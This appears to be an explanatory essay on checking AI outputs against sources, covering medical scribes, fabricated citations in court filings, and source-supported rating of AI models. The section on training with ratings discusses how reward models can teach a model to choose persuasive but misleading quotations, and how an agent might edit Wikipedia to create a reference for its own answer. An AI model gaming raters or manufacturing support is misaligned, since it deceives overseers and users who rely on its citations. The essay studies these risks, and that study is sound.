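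A more basic problem is that the physicians rated drafts of their own consultations, typically about four hours afterwards, and could report only the errors they noticed. If they noticed 60% of the serious ones, the true rate was 8.9%. Taylor recommends that future studies have several reviewers compare drafts with transcripts, which would catch errors that the physician has forgotten or never noticed.

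### What the edits show

The scribe's vendor also measured how much the physicians edited the notes, though technical problems limited the note-by-note data to 960 notes. Physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note and made no edits to 143 notes (14.9%). The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians.

The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so far more than 15% of notes could have gone unedited without harm. In the commentary *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026), an analyst in the medical-billing industry, nonetheless treats the unedited notes as a sign that doctors are paying less attention.

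Heavy editing is just as hard to interpret. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists had no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in their 21 notes that had editing data. They were presumably adapting the text to their specialty or their own style. If a clinic measured checking by the share of words changed, it would rank these specialists far above the family doctors, whose median was 8%, without knowing who had caught more errors.

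In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the finished versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They classified 713 edits, some under several headings. Tests and procedures came up in 40% of edits, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Changes of tone or certainty were much rarer. In one example, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", correcting a meaningless dose of an epilepsy drug.

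These clinicians were clearly reading for medical content, but the sample included only notes that someone had edited, and the researchers had no count of the errors that clinicians left in. Many edits added detail that the patient may never have heard, for example by changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", a form that resists treatment. The doctor could make that correction from medical knowledge alone, so it doesn't show that anyone compared the draft with the conversation.

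### How often clinicians say they check

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) asked staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, about using AI to write clinical documents. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used it at least weekly. These regular users said they verified an average of 70% of the AI's outputs line by line before putting them in a patient's record, and 64% had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

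Users who trusted the AI more tended to check its outputs less (correlation −0.31). Those who had found a clinically relevant error said they verified 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who hadn't. Finding errors may have led users to check more, but users who check more also find more errors, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

The 70% measures something slightly different from the checking rate (v). Most of these users (89%) worked with ChatGPT, typically on discharge summaries and referral letters, rather than with a scribe that records consultations. The question also didn't specify a source, and someone can read a letter line by line without opening the test results it describes. People may also overstate how carefully they work, and only 40% of the staff invited to take part ended up in the analysis.

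In their August 2025 survey of British GPs, Blease and colleagues asked about errors in scribes' notes and corrections to them, but not about checking the notes. About a third of users (32%) said they found errors often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. Fourteen percent judged the errors to have significant or critical implications. GPs saw more errors when several people were in the room, when the patient had a complicated history and when the patient's first language was not English. A GP who reports few errors may have a good scribe and simple cases, or may not be looking closely.

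### Doctors reviewing drafts with known errors

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary-care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients. Four drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelled drug name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
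- a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarizes a study in which 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient messages, including four with errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only five caught the one involving ketoacidosis. One doctor corrected all four drafts. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

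Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed the error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edited draft may therefore still contain a significant error.

The result doesn't fully apply to consultation notes. The doctors had never met these patients, so they had no memory to compare with the drafts. They also needed medical knowledge to spot the outdated vaccine advice, because nothing in a patient's message would have contradicted it. Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

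Human review worked much better on an older task, checking notes produced by speech recognition. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which it reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition without a language model more often produces phrases that make no sense, which may be easier to spot than fluent but invented statements.

At a rate of 5.3%, roughly 400 of the 7,545 drafts at UC Davis would have contained a serious error that review might have caught.

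| Assumption about review | v × d | Notes still containing a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 403 (5.3%) |
| Doctors check 70% of notes and find a third of the errors in those | 23% | 309 (4.1%) |
| Doctors correct a third of all errors, as in Biro's experiment | 33% | 268 (3.6%) |
| Review works as well as it did for speech recognition | 88% | 49 (0.7%) |

The second row may be too pessimistic. Biro's doctors might have skimmed some drafts. If so, their one-third already reflects skipped checks, and multiplying it by 70% counts those twice. UC Davis doctors could also draw on their memory of the patient. But the spread from 49 to 309 notes shows that the error rate of the drafts is a poor guide to the safety of the finished records. Narrowing that range would require comparing signed notes with the recordings while the recordings still exist.

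### How long the recording lasts

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that health organisations can delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed the summary as accurate and adequate. It suggests telling patients, "The recording will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate." The doctor can consult the recording during the review if the product allows it, but nobody can check the doctor's review against the recording after it is deleted.

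Other organisations keep the material for a fixed time. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft keeps its scribe's audio and transcripts for up to 90 days, according to the article reprinted in the Oman Observer. SimplePractice, which makes software for therapists and other small practices, deletes the audio as soon as it is transcribed, so a therapist cannot check the transcript against the recording. The therapist can still check the note against the transcript, but has seven days to sign the note before the software deletes the transcript and the draft.

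There are good reasons to delete recordings. Patients tell doctors things they tell nobody else, and a stolen recording could expose those secrets. Ontario's privacy commissioner warns that it may be "virtually impossible to de-identify" a voice. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that patients also talk about relatives and friends, who have not agreed to any recording. O´Kane and colleagues cite a study in which 82% of patients consented to a scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55% after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. Some patients said they would censor themselves, and if being recorded makes patients leave out their symptoms, the recording is of little use as a source.

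Legal risk is a less attractive reason for deleting transcripts. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, attributes hospitals' prompt deletion of transcripts mainly to fear of malpractice suits. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* gives one source of that fear, which is that a court could order a hospital to hand over a transcript that contradicts the signed note. But a checker needs to find such contradictions, and deleting the transcript protects the hospital from the evidence without correcting the patient's record.

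*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which clinics restrict access to the audio, keep it until the doctor has validated the transcript or for a short fixed period so that auditors can sample it, and then delete it permanently. NHS England's guidance already allows organisations to keep recordings longer to monitor a scribe's safety and accuracy. A clinic that kept recordings of 50 randomly chosen consultations a month could estimate its remaining error rate while deleting nearly everything else on schedule.

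Patients could also help check these notes. They heard the conversation, and a wrong diagnosis in the record harms them most. In the UK, they have a legal right to copies of any recordings and transcripts that still exist, and NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion when someone asks for them. American patients typically can't get either. If a clinic deletes the recording when the doctor signs the note, a patient who first sees the note a week later has no recording to compare it with.

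### Links from the note to the recording

Some AI scribes include source links in their drafts. Abridge, for example, lets a doctor select a passage in the note, see the part of the transcript it is based on and play the matching audio. This would make it practical to check a single doubtful dose.

The UC Davis pilot counted edits, and the Romanian and British surveys relied on what clinicians reported. None of them counted how often anyone opened a transcript or played a recording, so they don't measure how much busy doctors use such links. A vendor could collect that information fairly easily, because its software has to fetch the audio each time. A useful trial would give some doctors links and others a plain transcript, then have independent listeners compare both groups' signed notes with the recordings. The listeners should count omissions separately, because links don't lead doctors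 to what a note left out.

### What regulators ask doctors to do

Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official English-language documents that bear on AI scribes, 13 of which address them directly. Those 13 consistently treat the AI's note as a draft until a clinician has reviewed it, and they make that review the main protection against errors. Atiku calls this arrangement a "drafting fiction". It resembles a legal fiction, and the term doesn't imply dishonesty. Everyone agrees to treat the text as provisional until a clinician signs it, which turns it into a medical record and makes the clinician responsible for it.

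The documents warn of fairly specific problems. Australia's safety commission warns of invented diagnoses and of confusion between "medication" and "mediation". A Welsh health board warns that scribes can swap "does" and "does not", and NHS England warns of automation bias. A health-technology centre in south-west England tested several scribes and found errors in summaries from all of them. Accuracy also changed over time as suppliers updated their software, so what a doctor has learned about where a scribe tends to fail may be out of date within a few months.

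These documents are much vaguer about how to check a note. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health requires clinicians to confirm that a note is "true, accurate, and complete". Atiku objects that such standards don't specify whether the clinician should compare the note with memory, the transcript, the audio or something else, and that few of the documents state how long a careful review should take. If an employer schedules no time for the review, the clinician still takes the blame for any error left in the note. Atiku wants future guidance to define reasonable verification, protect time for it and require monitoring across accents, languages and speech differences.

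One person coded all the documents. The search covered only English-language material up to May 2026, so stricter rules may exist elsewhere. Some of the guidance is also more concrete than the general criticism suggests. NHS England requires a check every time, soon enough for "a meaningful review". It also suggests that when the scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may need to confirm the translation. Ontario expects software to flag unreviewed content and block its disclosure until someone has reviewed it.

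Ontario's block has the same weakness as the insurer's rule about opening the recording, since it doesn't ensure that anyone compares the note with anything. NHS England also suggests ending letters with a line stating that a professional has reviewed them and takes responsibility for the content. If a clinic built that line into its template, it would appear even on letters nobody had read.

A workable definition might name the statements to check and the source to check them against. A clinic could require doctors to play the linked audio for every new diagnosis, drug and dose, and let them check the rest from memory. If an average note had four such statements and each took 20 seconds, a GP with 26 patients would spend about 35 minutes a day on the checks. The regular users in Romania estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day. They mostly used ChatGPT for letters, so a scribe might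 save more. But a clinic that has already filled the saved time with extra appointments would have none left for these checks.

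## Certificates, hyperlinks and attached copies in court filings

Courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI made up, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Yet a duty to check sources should work in court filings if it works anywhere. The cases that a lawyer cites in a brief stay public indefinitely, while a clinic may delete the recording behind a note within days. The other side also has a strong reason to read those cases, because finding an error may win it the argument.

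Suppose the van's owner sues the driver, and the owner's lawyer has an AI system draft a brief. The draft might cite a case that doesn't exist, attribute an invented quotation to a real case, or misdescribe a real case. For instance, it might claim a court held that failing to see another vehicle is always negligent, when the court held only that a jury may find it negligent. Searching for the case by name exposes the first error, and searching its text for the quoted words exposes the second. To catch the third, someone has to read and understand the decision.

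Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, records these types of error in a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. In early May 2026, 48 of the 50 most recent decisions listed had a recorded error type. Of those 48, 42 involved something invented, usually a case, and 21 involved a false quotation or a misdescribed source; 15 involved both. The database includes only errors that a court noticed, so it probably understates how common misdescriptions are, since they are the hardest to notice.

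### The duty under Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure required lawyers to check their legal claims long before they had AI. A lawyer who signs and files a document certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule also applies to people who represent themselves.

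Judges apply Rule 11 to citations, though the rule doesn't mention them. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), guidance from the chambers of Magistrate Judge Jason A. Robertson in a federal court in Oklahoma, says that under the rule, filers certify that cited authorities "exist and are accurately represented". It adds that a reasonable inquiry requires a human to verify them, and that disclosing the use of AI doesn't excuse an error. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases invented by ChatGPT.

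Courts enforce Rule 11 only after a document is filed, and nobody at the courthouse normally checks its citations before then. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document, although the judge can act without waiting. A lawyer who skips the check can therefore hope that the opponent will do it for free and leave time to correct any errors.

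The penalties are often small, too. Of the 50 decisions in Charlotin's list, 18 named a lawyer as the person who used AI. Nine of those led to a monetary penalty, with a median of $2,500. At $400 an hour, six hours of reading the cited cases would cost about as much, and a lawyer who skips the reading pays the penalty only if someone finds the error. Lawyers who are caught also risk professional discipline and public embarrassment.

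Still, lawyers' explanations suggest misplaced trust more often than a calculated risk. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes eight filings in which outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm cited nonexistent authorities. The lawyer who used the AI tool wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and that it checked its own citations. In another case, five lawyers for one party signed filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority, and none of them checked it adequately. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five had violated Rule 11.

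In a California appeal, *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a written procedure failed in the same way. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reproduces part of the decision. A lawyer's office had protocols requiring people to verify all AI outputs against primary sources. During breaks in another trial, he added AI-supplied quotations to a brief and asked his paralegal to check them, but she thought he had already checked them himself.

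The court held that the plan would have been inadequate even if the paralegal had checked every quotation, because lawyers must read the authorities they cite. It also thought the quotations should have made the lawyer suspicious. They stated exactly the point he wanted to make, and one supposedly came from a 26-year-old decision of California's highest court, yet he had found nothing like them when he researched the same issue earlier. The court fined him $1,500 but declined to award sanctions to his opponents, who had found some of the errors themselves.

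### Certificates

At least 300 judges have adopted orders or local rules on AI, some of which require lawyers to disclose its use or certify that they verified the output, according to National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025).

Florida replaced its local versions with a single statewide rule on 15 June 2026. Under Rule 2.515(d)(2), as amended in the Florida Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), each signer represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The signer also represents that they have read the document, that there are good grounds to support it, and that they aren't filing it for delay. Only the representation about good grounds is limited to the best of the signer's knowledge. A lawyer who believes a fake case is real therefore still appears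 to violate the new requirement, though the judge doesn't have to impose a sanction. Sanctions can range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

The Florida rule covers every filing, whether or not anyone used AI, so it also applies to a lawyer who didn't know that a colleague had used a chatbot. But it doesn't require the signer to open the cited cases. Nor does the signer have to add a statement to the document, because filing it counts as making the promise. The phrase "accurately cited" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers a nonexistent case and probably covers a false quotation. A lawyer who misdescribed a real case could argue that the name, volume and page were all accurate, though the promise about good grounds might still apply.

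The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver that covers six western states, has gone further with new rules published on 20 November 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027 (*FRAP and Local Rules*). Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that lawyers and people representing themselves who use AI must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. If a document breaks the rule, the court may strike it, treat the affected issue as waived, or dismiss the appeal. It can also order the party to pay some of the opponent's legal fees.

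The version proposed in September was broader. It would also have required filers to certify that a person had checked the legal analysis, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story. That check would cover filings that misdescribe a case. Henderson's account of the final rule mentions only authorities and quotations.

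Requiring a human check means a lawyer can no longer rely on an AI tool to check itself, as State Farm's lawyer thought hers had. But the court sees only the certificate, and a lawyer who wrongly believes that a paralegal checked the citations can sign it in good faith. A certificate can cover all three kinds of error, but it stops an error only if it leads someone to look at the case.

### A correction that kept the error

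Even a specific warning may not lead a lawyer back to the source. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's business court. In January 2026, the defendants complained to the judge that the plaintiffs' brief contained some fake quotations and made-up legal principles. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with an AI tool without checking the citations, and he filed a corrected version. He had removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

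Removing the quotation marks turned the quotations into paraphrases, which made the remaining errors harder to find. A reader could no longer expose an error by searching the decision for the quoted words and had to read the decision instead. The defendants, who had already read the decisions, objected again.

This lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed training on AI ethics. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because of its policy and training. She saw no point in requiring another course because he had already taken several and led training himself.

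Masnick reported in Techdirt in June 2026 that lawyers for an American campaign group, after fake cases were found in their brief, filed a correction that contained more fake cases. A rule could require anyone correcting a false quotation to file the relevant page of the decision and explain what the decision holds. This would take little time, because by then everyone knows which cases to check.

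### Hyperlinks

Requiring a hyperlink makes the lawyer do something that others can see and test. Oliver Roberts, the lawyer who wrote the National Law Review article on fabricated authorities, proposes a model Hyperlink Rule that would require every citation in an electronically filed document to have a working link to an official government source or a reputable legal database. A lawyer who tried to cite an invented case would have no page to link to.

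New York's 2020 order for its Commercial Division, which hears business disputes, requires electronically filed documents to link to other documents in the court's own file. It only encourages links to decisions and statutes, but lets judges require them. The order shows that courts can manage such links, although the state adopted it before lawyers were widely using generative AI.

Illinois may have gone further, but this remains unconfirmed until the Illinois Supreme Court publishes a text. eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* repeats a claim from Project Counsel Media that Illinois "will be the first court system to formalize" the hyperlink requirement, but gives no rule number, order or starting date. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) discusses Illinois in June but mentions no such rule, only guidance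 that judges shouldn't require lawyers to disclose AI use.

Links should stop many invented cases, but Roberts goes too far in calling the rule "self-executing." According to eDiscovery Today, Tyler Maulsby, a legal-ethics specialist who represented one of the *Mata* lawyers, objects that AI tools can invent web addresses too. Somebody has to click on an invented address to find out that it doesn't open a real decision. Court software could test the links, but a commercial database may show it a login page whether or not the case exists. A link might also open a real case with a different name.

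Under a hyperlink rule, false quotations would still go unnoticed unless someone searched the linked text. The link makes that search quicker because the judge and the opponent don't have to find the case first. Misdescriptions of a case are harder to detect, and a working link may make them more convincing. Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, warns that people who find a case on a court's website may feel reassured and not read closely enough to see whether the judge said what the chatbot claims. Legal AI tools already supply links, as Maulsby points out, and lawyers who don't follow them still file false citations.

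### Attached copies

In the June National Law Review article, Ryan Walter proposes requiring lawyers to file a copy of every case they cite. The court's filing system would compare the attached copies with the table of authorities, the list of cited cases at the front of a brief, and reject the brief if any copy were missing. Of the three measures, only this one keeps an error out of the record without relying on a person to notice it.

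In *Mata*, the judge ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions they had cited, and they filed text that ChatGPT had made up. This contradicts Walter's argument that an invented case could never pass because it has no text to attach. A program that only matched names would have accepted the made-up text. To stop fake cases reliably, the system would have to compare each copy with an official version, much as a court authenticates any other document. But a court with access to the official versions could look up each citation itself and wouldn't need the lawyer's copies.

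The attached text would make a second automatic check possible, though Walter doesn't propose it. Software could search each decision for the words that the brief puts in quotation marks and flag any that are missing. This would catch most invented quotations, although the software would need to allow for legitimate omissions and changes marked with brackets. The check would have flagged the first brief in *Leiske* but not the second, because with the quotation marks removed there was nothing to search for.

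Downloading a case doesn't require reading it either. In the collision lawsuit, the owner's lawyer could attach the real decision on negligence and still misstate its holding. The driver's lawyer would have the decision at hand but would have to read it to find the error.

### What the count of cases can show

Walter and Roberts both argue that certificates have failed because the number of cases kept rising. The published totals from Charlotin's database do show rapid growth, followed by an apparent slowdown:

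| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | 129 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | about 2.7 |
| 26 March 2026 | 1,180 | 5.4 |
| 8 May 2026 | 1,398 | 5.1 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.4 |
| 17 November 2026 | more than 2,000 | at least 2.7 |

The May 2025 total comes from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content in at least 129 documented court cases*. The December total comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which reported that about 90% of the decisions dated from 2025. The June total comes from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

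Henderson reports that Charlotin found a worldwide fall in 2026 and attributes it to greater awareness and better language models. The totals are consistent with a fall during the year, from more than five additions a day to perhaps three. They don't suggest that 2026 had fewer cases than 2025, because the database gained almost 1,300 decisions between late December and mid-November, though some of those were probably older decisions that Charlotin found late.

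Few of the new rules could have caused the slowdown. The Tenth Circuit's rule isn't in force yet. Florida's took effect less than two weeks after the June count, but it applies to only one state in a worldwide database. Courts also often rule months after a filing, so last summer's decisions partly concern briefs filed in the spring.

Better models are a plausible cause. Губайловский's Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports that Stanford researchers found the newest models almost never invent references. That would reduce fake cases even if lawyers checked no more carefully. It could also make the database less complete. If models now cite real cases but misdescribe some of them, opponents and judges will miss more of the errors, and the database's count will fall more than the number of faulty briefs does.

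The count also depends on how many people use AI and how often judges write about the errors they find. If lawyers filed three times as many AI-assisted briefs and the rate of fake citations halved, the number of cases would still rise by half. Neither the earlier growth nor the later fall can therefore prove whether certificates worked. The fall also wasn't universal. A British tracker's count of confirmed and suspected cases rose from 76 on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 on 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

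A court could learn more by taking a random sample of briefs from before and after a new rule and checking every citation in them. The briefs and most of the decisions are public, so reviewers wouldn't have to preserve the sources themselves or get anyone's consent to use them. They would need to count misdescribed cases separately from fake ones, because a rule might eliminate fake cases without affecting how often real ones are misdescribed.

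### Redundancy, burden and access

Opponents of special AI rules argue that Rule 11 already forbids everything those rules forbid. The federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certificate in 2023 and dropped it the next year after lawyers made this argument. According to Mondaq, a federal judge in eastern Virginia said in June 2026 that her division planned no AI-specific orders, but that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions. The Tenth Circuit's clerk, quoted by InternetUA, accepted that lawyers already have to check their filings but said the court still sees cases where they haven't.

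That reply shows that the old duty isn't enough, but not that restating it will help. The Tenth Circuit could already punish violations. In December 2025 it gave misuse of AI as an alternative ground for dismissing an appeal (Tenth Circuit, 2025), and two months later it fined a lawyer $1,000 for citing nonexistent cases. A certificate may be more useful to people who have never heard of Rule 11 than to lawyers who sign under it every week. The objection applies less to links and copies, because Rule 11 doesn't require either.

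Hyperlinks and attached copies take more work. Roberts and Walter both answer that lawyers already have to verify their citations, so adding a link or saving a file takes little extra time. That is true for careful lawyers, who already have the case open. But a brief that cites 40 cases of 20 pages each would need 800 pages of attachments, and preparing them would not improve a careful lawyer's brief. Checking citations automatically against a public database would spare these lawyers most of this work.

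Access is the harder problem. People who represented themselves accounted for 28 of the 50 decisions in Charlotin's May list. The model Hyperlink Rule exempts them unless a judge orders otherwise, presumably because many have no legal database and struggle with filing software. With that exemption, even a perfect rule would have stopped invented material in at most 14 of the 50 cases, 13 involving lawyers and one involving a prosecutor.

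Florida and the Tenth Circuit include people without lawyers. These people face sanctions as severe as dismissal for trusting the only legal help they could afford. It would be gentler for the filing system to look up each citation and warn the person before accepting the document. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, already builds free tools that check AI's legal work against court records.

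People without lawyers are also at a disadvantage when the other side files the faulty brief. If the driver in the collision case can't afford a lawyer, a link or an attached copy lets the driver open the decision that the owner's lawyer misdescribed, but the driver still has to know enough law to recognise the error.

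## Source checks in training and judging AI models

A driver who opens a legal decision that an AI model has misdescribed may not know enough law to judge it. AI developers face the same problem when they pay people to rate a model's answers, because a rater who never studied economics can't easily tell which of two explanations of inflation is correct. If the model quotes its sources, the rater only has to judge whether the quotation supports the answer. Developers use the ratings to train the model, so any weakness in how raters check sources affects what the model learns.

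### Turning ratings into a reward

OpenAI was among the first to try this. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the language model GPT-3 that searched the web, copied extracts from the pages it opened and then wrote an answer citing them. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

Raters took about ten minutes to compare two answers to the same question, each with its extracts. In the full procedure, they judged whether the references were trustworthy, marked how well they backed each claim and then chose the better answer overall. The instructions didn't require them to research the facts themselves. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues argue that whether a claim is supported is easier to judge than whether a technical claim is true,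 and that raters will agree on it more often. Two raters still agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the final choice in 90% of comparisons, so the ratings don't show how often they checked individual claims.

The team used about 16,000 comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a rater will prefer. It gives each answer a score, r, and the difference between two scores determines the prediction:

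P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance. The reward model was trained only on the overall choices, so its training data did not include which claims raters had marked as unsupported.

The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. 56% of the time, raters preferred these answers to ones people had written using the same browser. In a separate comparison, new raters saw WebGPT's answers without citations and preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

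*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model that gave raters less to read by producing a single quotation with each answer. Software forced the quotation to match a retrieved page word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

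These raters evidently read the quotations. When the researchers paired correct answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, raters accepted only 3.5% of the pairs, compared with 83.5% when the evidence was the passage that contained the answer. The conditions were unusually favourable for checking, since the evidence was short and already on the screen, and the researchers had selected the raters for careful work.

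Raters accepted GopherCite's answers to 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. For each factual question, a reward model picked the best of 64 answers. Without this selection, when GopherCite wrote just one answer per question, raters accepted 50%. When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions on which its answers scored lowest, raters accepted about 90% of the remaining factual answers and 80% of the remaining explanations.

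### Learning to find persuasive evidence

Both teams warned that this training could teach a model to choose quotations that persuade raters instead of ones that represent the evidence fairly. Generating many answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest makes this worse. Suppose 2% of a model's answers rest on a misleading but very persuasive quotation, and the reward model scores those answers above all the honest ones. If the model writes 64 answers instead of one, the chance that the highest-scoring answer is misleading rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%.

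Menick and colleagues gave GopherCite's reward model only what the raters saw, so it couldn't detect missing context. The raters would have taken the driver's words "I'd seen the van", cut from a sentence that meant the opposite, as good evidence, and the reward model would have scored the quote accordingly.

A quotation can also support a false answer. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters accepted 59% of the answers as plausible and supported, but judged only 22% to be both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A true answer would have been harder to support, because few web pages explicitly deny that Red Bull gives people wings. Rewarding quotations can therefore make a model less likely to give true answers that nobody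 has written down.

WebGPT gave true and informative answers to 54% of the TruthfulQA questions. Nakano and colleagues credit this result to its preference for reliable sources, which they say came from the search engine's filtering and their own instructions to raters. They also worried that a model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. WebGPT could only run searches and follow links, but many current AI agents can fill in forms.

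### Verified quotations in a debate

Both teams suggested debate as a way to expose selective quotation. Two experts argue for opposite answers, and each can quote what the other left out. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this with people in every role. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read a science-fiction story, and a judge who hadn't read it had to choose between two answers to a hard question about it.

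In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew the words were in the story. A round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard from one expert, whom the researchers assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time.

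Judges reported how likely they thought each answer was and could ask for more rounds. Their score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. The first term rewards judges for reporting their honest estimate, and the second makes them pay for more evidence. For a judge who gives the correct answer an 80% chance, one more round pays off if it raises that figure to at least 83%.

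Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and debates used only 61% as much quoted text. Software verified the quotations in both, so verification can't explain the difference. Debates probably did better because an opponent could answer misleading arguments. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, when judges may already have been more practised. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation.

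When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 wasn't yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving for having an opponent to make a difference. AI debaters did help judges in a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, who used similar stories and also marked genuine quotations. Human judges who couldn't read the stories answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, and 60% when they saw only the question and possible answers.

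Verifying a quotation confirms that the source contains those words, but the next sentence may reverse their meaning, another passage may contradict them, or the source may be wrong. An opponent with access to the whole source can help with the first two problems, but the insurance adjuster's summary goes into the claim file without anyone arguing against it.

### How an automated checker works

At ten minutes each, the 21,500 comparisons that Nakano and colleagues collected would have taken raters about 3,600 hours. Developers therefore increasingly use programs to judge support. A typical support checker works in four steps:

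1. It splits the output into separate claims.
2. For each claim, it retrieves the cited passage or the closest matches in the source.
3. It scores how strongly the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage should accept the claim.
4. It flags claims that score below a chosen threshold.

The third step is the difficult one. Some scoring programs measure how similar the two texts are, and others use a model trained on pairs of sentences that people have labelled. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested whether a scorer that works well on one dataset also works on others. It compared eight scorers with human judgements of whether sources supported statements in AI answers.

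The table shows results for three of the scorers. Each figure is the chance that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported statement above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.50 is no better than random guessing. The entailment model was trained on labelled sentence pairs, BERTScore measures similarity of wording in context, and MiniCheck was built specifically to check whether a source supports a statement.

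| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
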